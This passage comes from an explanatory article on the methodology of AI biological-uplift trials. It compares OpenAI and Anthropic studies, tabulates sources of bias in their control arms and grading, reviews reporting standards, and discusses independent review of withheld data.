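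| | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Anthropic, protocol trial | Anthropic, scenario trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained biologists | 50, in two arms of 25 | 28 in three groups, plus 21 in an earlier trial | 10 |
| Task | Five short written tasks | One long written protocol | One long written plan |
| What controls could use | The internet without AI | The internet | No control arm described |
| Earlier AI use | Very few used AI daily | Not described | Not described |
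| Checks on controls | Proctor watched screens, no phones | Not described | Does not apply |
| Graders blinded | Yes, but no test of whether it worked | Not described | Not described |
| Model | Research version of GPT-4, without refusals or tools | Early snapshot of Mythos Preview without safeguards, with search | The same |
| Result | 0.88 points more accurate out of 10 | Significantly better protocols than controls | No plan that met Anthropic's bar |
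| Likely error | Too low for practised users | Direction unknown | Gives no uplift estimate |

The oldest trial is the best documented. It is also the least relevant to current models, and its experts' habits are no longer typical.

All three trials measured written work. OpenAI stresses that information alone isn't enough to create a biological threat, and Anthropic similarly notes the gap between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out. Written tasks probably overstate how much AI adds to success in the laboratory, since a lack of bench skills may hold people back even when the plan is good.

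### Signs of bias in a report

The directions in this table are relative to the uplift a trial would find if its controls followed the rules and had never relied on AI.

| Problem | How it shows in a report | Usual direction | Figure to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily AI users have to work without it | "Internet-only" controls, with nothing on their habits | Too high | Share of controls who use AI daily, and uplift by earlier use |
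| Controls secretly use AI | A rule against AI but no monitoring | Too low | Share of controls who used AI, from logs and a survey |
| Keen AI users refuse to take part | Only the number who took part | Too low | Number who refused, and how often they use AI |
| The AI arm lacks practice or ignores the model | No record of how much people used it | Too low for skilled users | Share who used the model, and messages per person |
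| Controls lose heart | More controls leave early or stop trying | Too high | Drop-out and hours worked in each arm |
| Controls try to prove a point | Controls work unusually long hours | Too low | Hours worked in each arm |
| Graders recognise AI writing | "Blinded" grading with no test of it | Either way | Guesses about the arm, right and wrong, for both arms |
| Models or time limits differ between groups | Results from several trials in one chart | Either way | Dates, snapshot and time limit for each group |

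A report can be missing half of these figures even if no one meant to hide anything. A small team may not have asked its controls about AI, and no later analysis can recover the answer. If several rows apply and imply biases in opposite directions, the sign of the overall bias is unknown unless the report gives enough numbers to estimate the size of each.

Small samples don't belong in the table because they can push the estimate either way. A reader should ask for the confidence interval whether the report claims a large uplift or none.

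### What the reporting standards require

Two documents set out what developers and researchers should report. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, but they apply to benchmark tests, in which a model answers questions without human participants. Its only advice on uplift trials is provisional and appears in an appendix. The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* are specifically for randomised trials with people.

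| Topic | McCaslin and colleagues | *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* |
|---|---|---|
| Control arm | Warn that a suitable control is hard to simulate | Name the control condition and justify it |
| Earlier AI use | Report participants' AI experience and any training | Measure AI use, skill and attitudes before the random draw |
| Contamination | Monitor it, and report the precautions and notable cases | Track use with logs or recordings, and compare the arms as assigned first |
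| Model version | State the exact version (a benchmark criterion) | Fix the version, and check whether changes affect the result |
| Blinding | Criteria for describing graders and how far they agree (for benchmarks) | Report it for participants, staff, graders and analysts |

Anthropic's description of the protocol trial falls short of these requirements on earlier AI use, contamination and blinding. It does better on model versions, because Anthropic states that it tested an earlier snapshot and explains why it considers that snapshot comparable. McCaslin and colleagues ask for this kind of comparison when a developer tests something other than the released model. OpenAI's 2024 study covers most of the topics in the table, although it came out before either document.

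Both documents leave the choice of control arm too open. The 2026 guidelines list "no tool" and "standard practice" among the acceptable controls. For habitual AI users, these are the withdrawal control and the usual-tools control, which differ greatly, yet a team could justify either one and comply. A stricter rule would also require the team to name the decision the trial is meant to inform and show that the control arm matches it.

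Researchers who follow the guidelines track how many people they screen and enrol, so their reports would show how many potential participants dropped out before the start, but not necessarily whether those people refused because they didn't want to work without AI. To account for contamination, the guidelines recommend the instrumental-variable estimate as a secondary check, but they don't warn that it overcorrects when controls secretly use a weaker tool than the study model.

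Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines makes trials better. The paper presents them as a starting point that needs expert review and pilot testing before institutions rely on them.

### What developers withhold, and why

OpenAI didn't publish its full list of tasks or its scoring scheme because it thought both could help someone create a biological threat. Participants had to pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. Each task concerned a different process and agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single method. OpenAI also limited the number of participants, partly because every repeat of the study exposes more people to dangerous information, so a small sample in this field doesn't always mean a small budget.

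This conflicts with the 2026 guidelines, under which researchers should put their data, scoring schemes and prompts in public archives, with no listed exception for dangerous material. McCaslin and colleagues have a more practical solution, in which a developer can leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

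Safety can justify withholding a task, but it is a poor reason for not reporting how often control participants use chatbots or whether anyone watched their screens. OpenAI reported both while keeping its tasks secret. A likelier explanation for some gaps, offered by McCaslin and colleagues, is that companies write these reports in a hurry, on commercial schedules. Companies also have an interest in the result, since each trial in the comparison above tested a product of the company that published it.

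An outside review of a later model makes the case for independent checks. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold for helping a well-resourced team create novel weapons. But it objects that this conclusion depends heavily on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of the model to assess several other risks, such as its ability to act autonomously, but disclosed no such assessment for biology and chemistry.

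The review proposes that a third party receive all the unpublished data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions. For an uplift trial, that third party could check the controls' earlier AI use, the monitoring records and the grading without revealing anything about the task.
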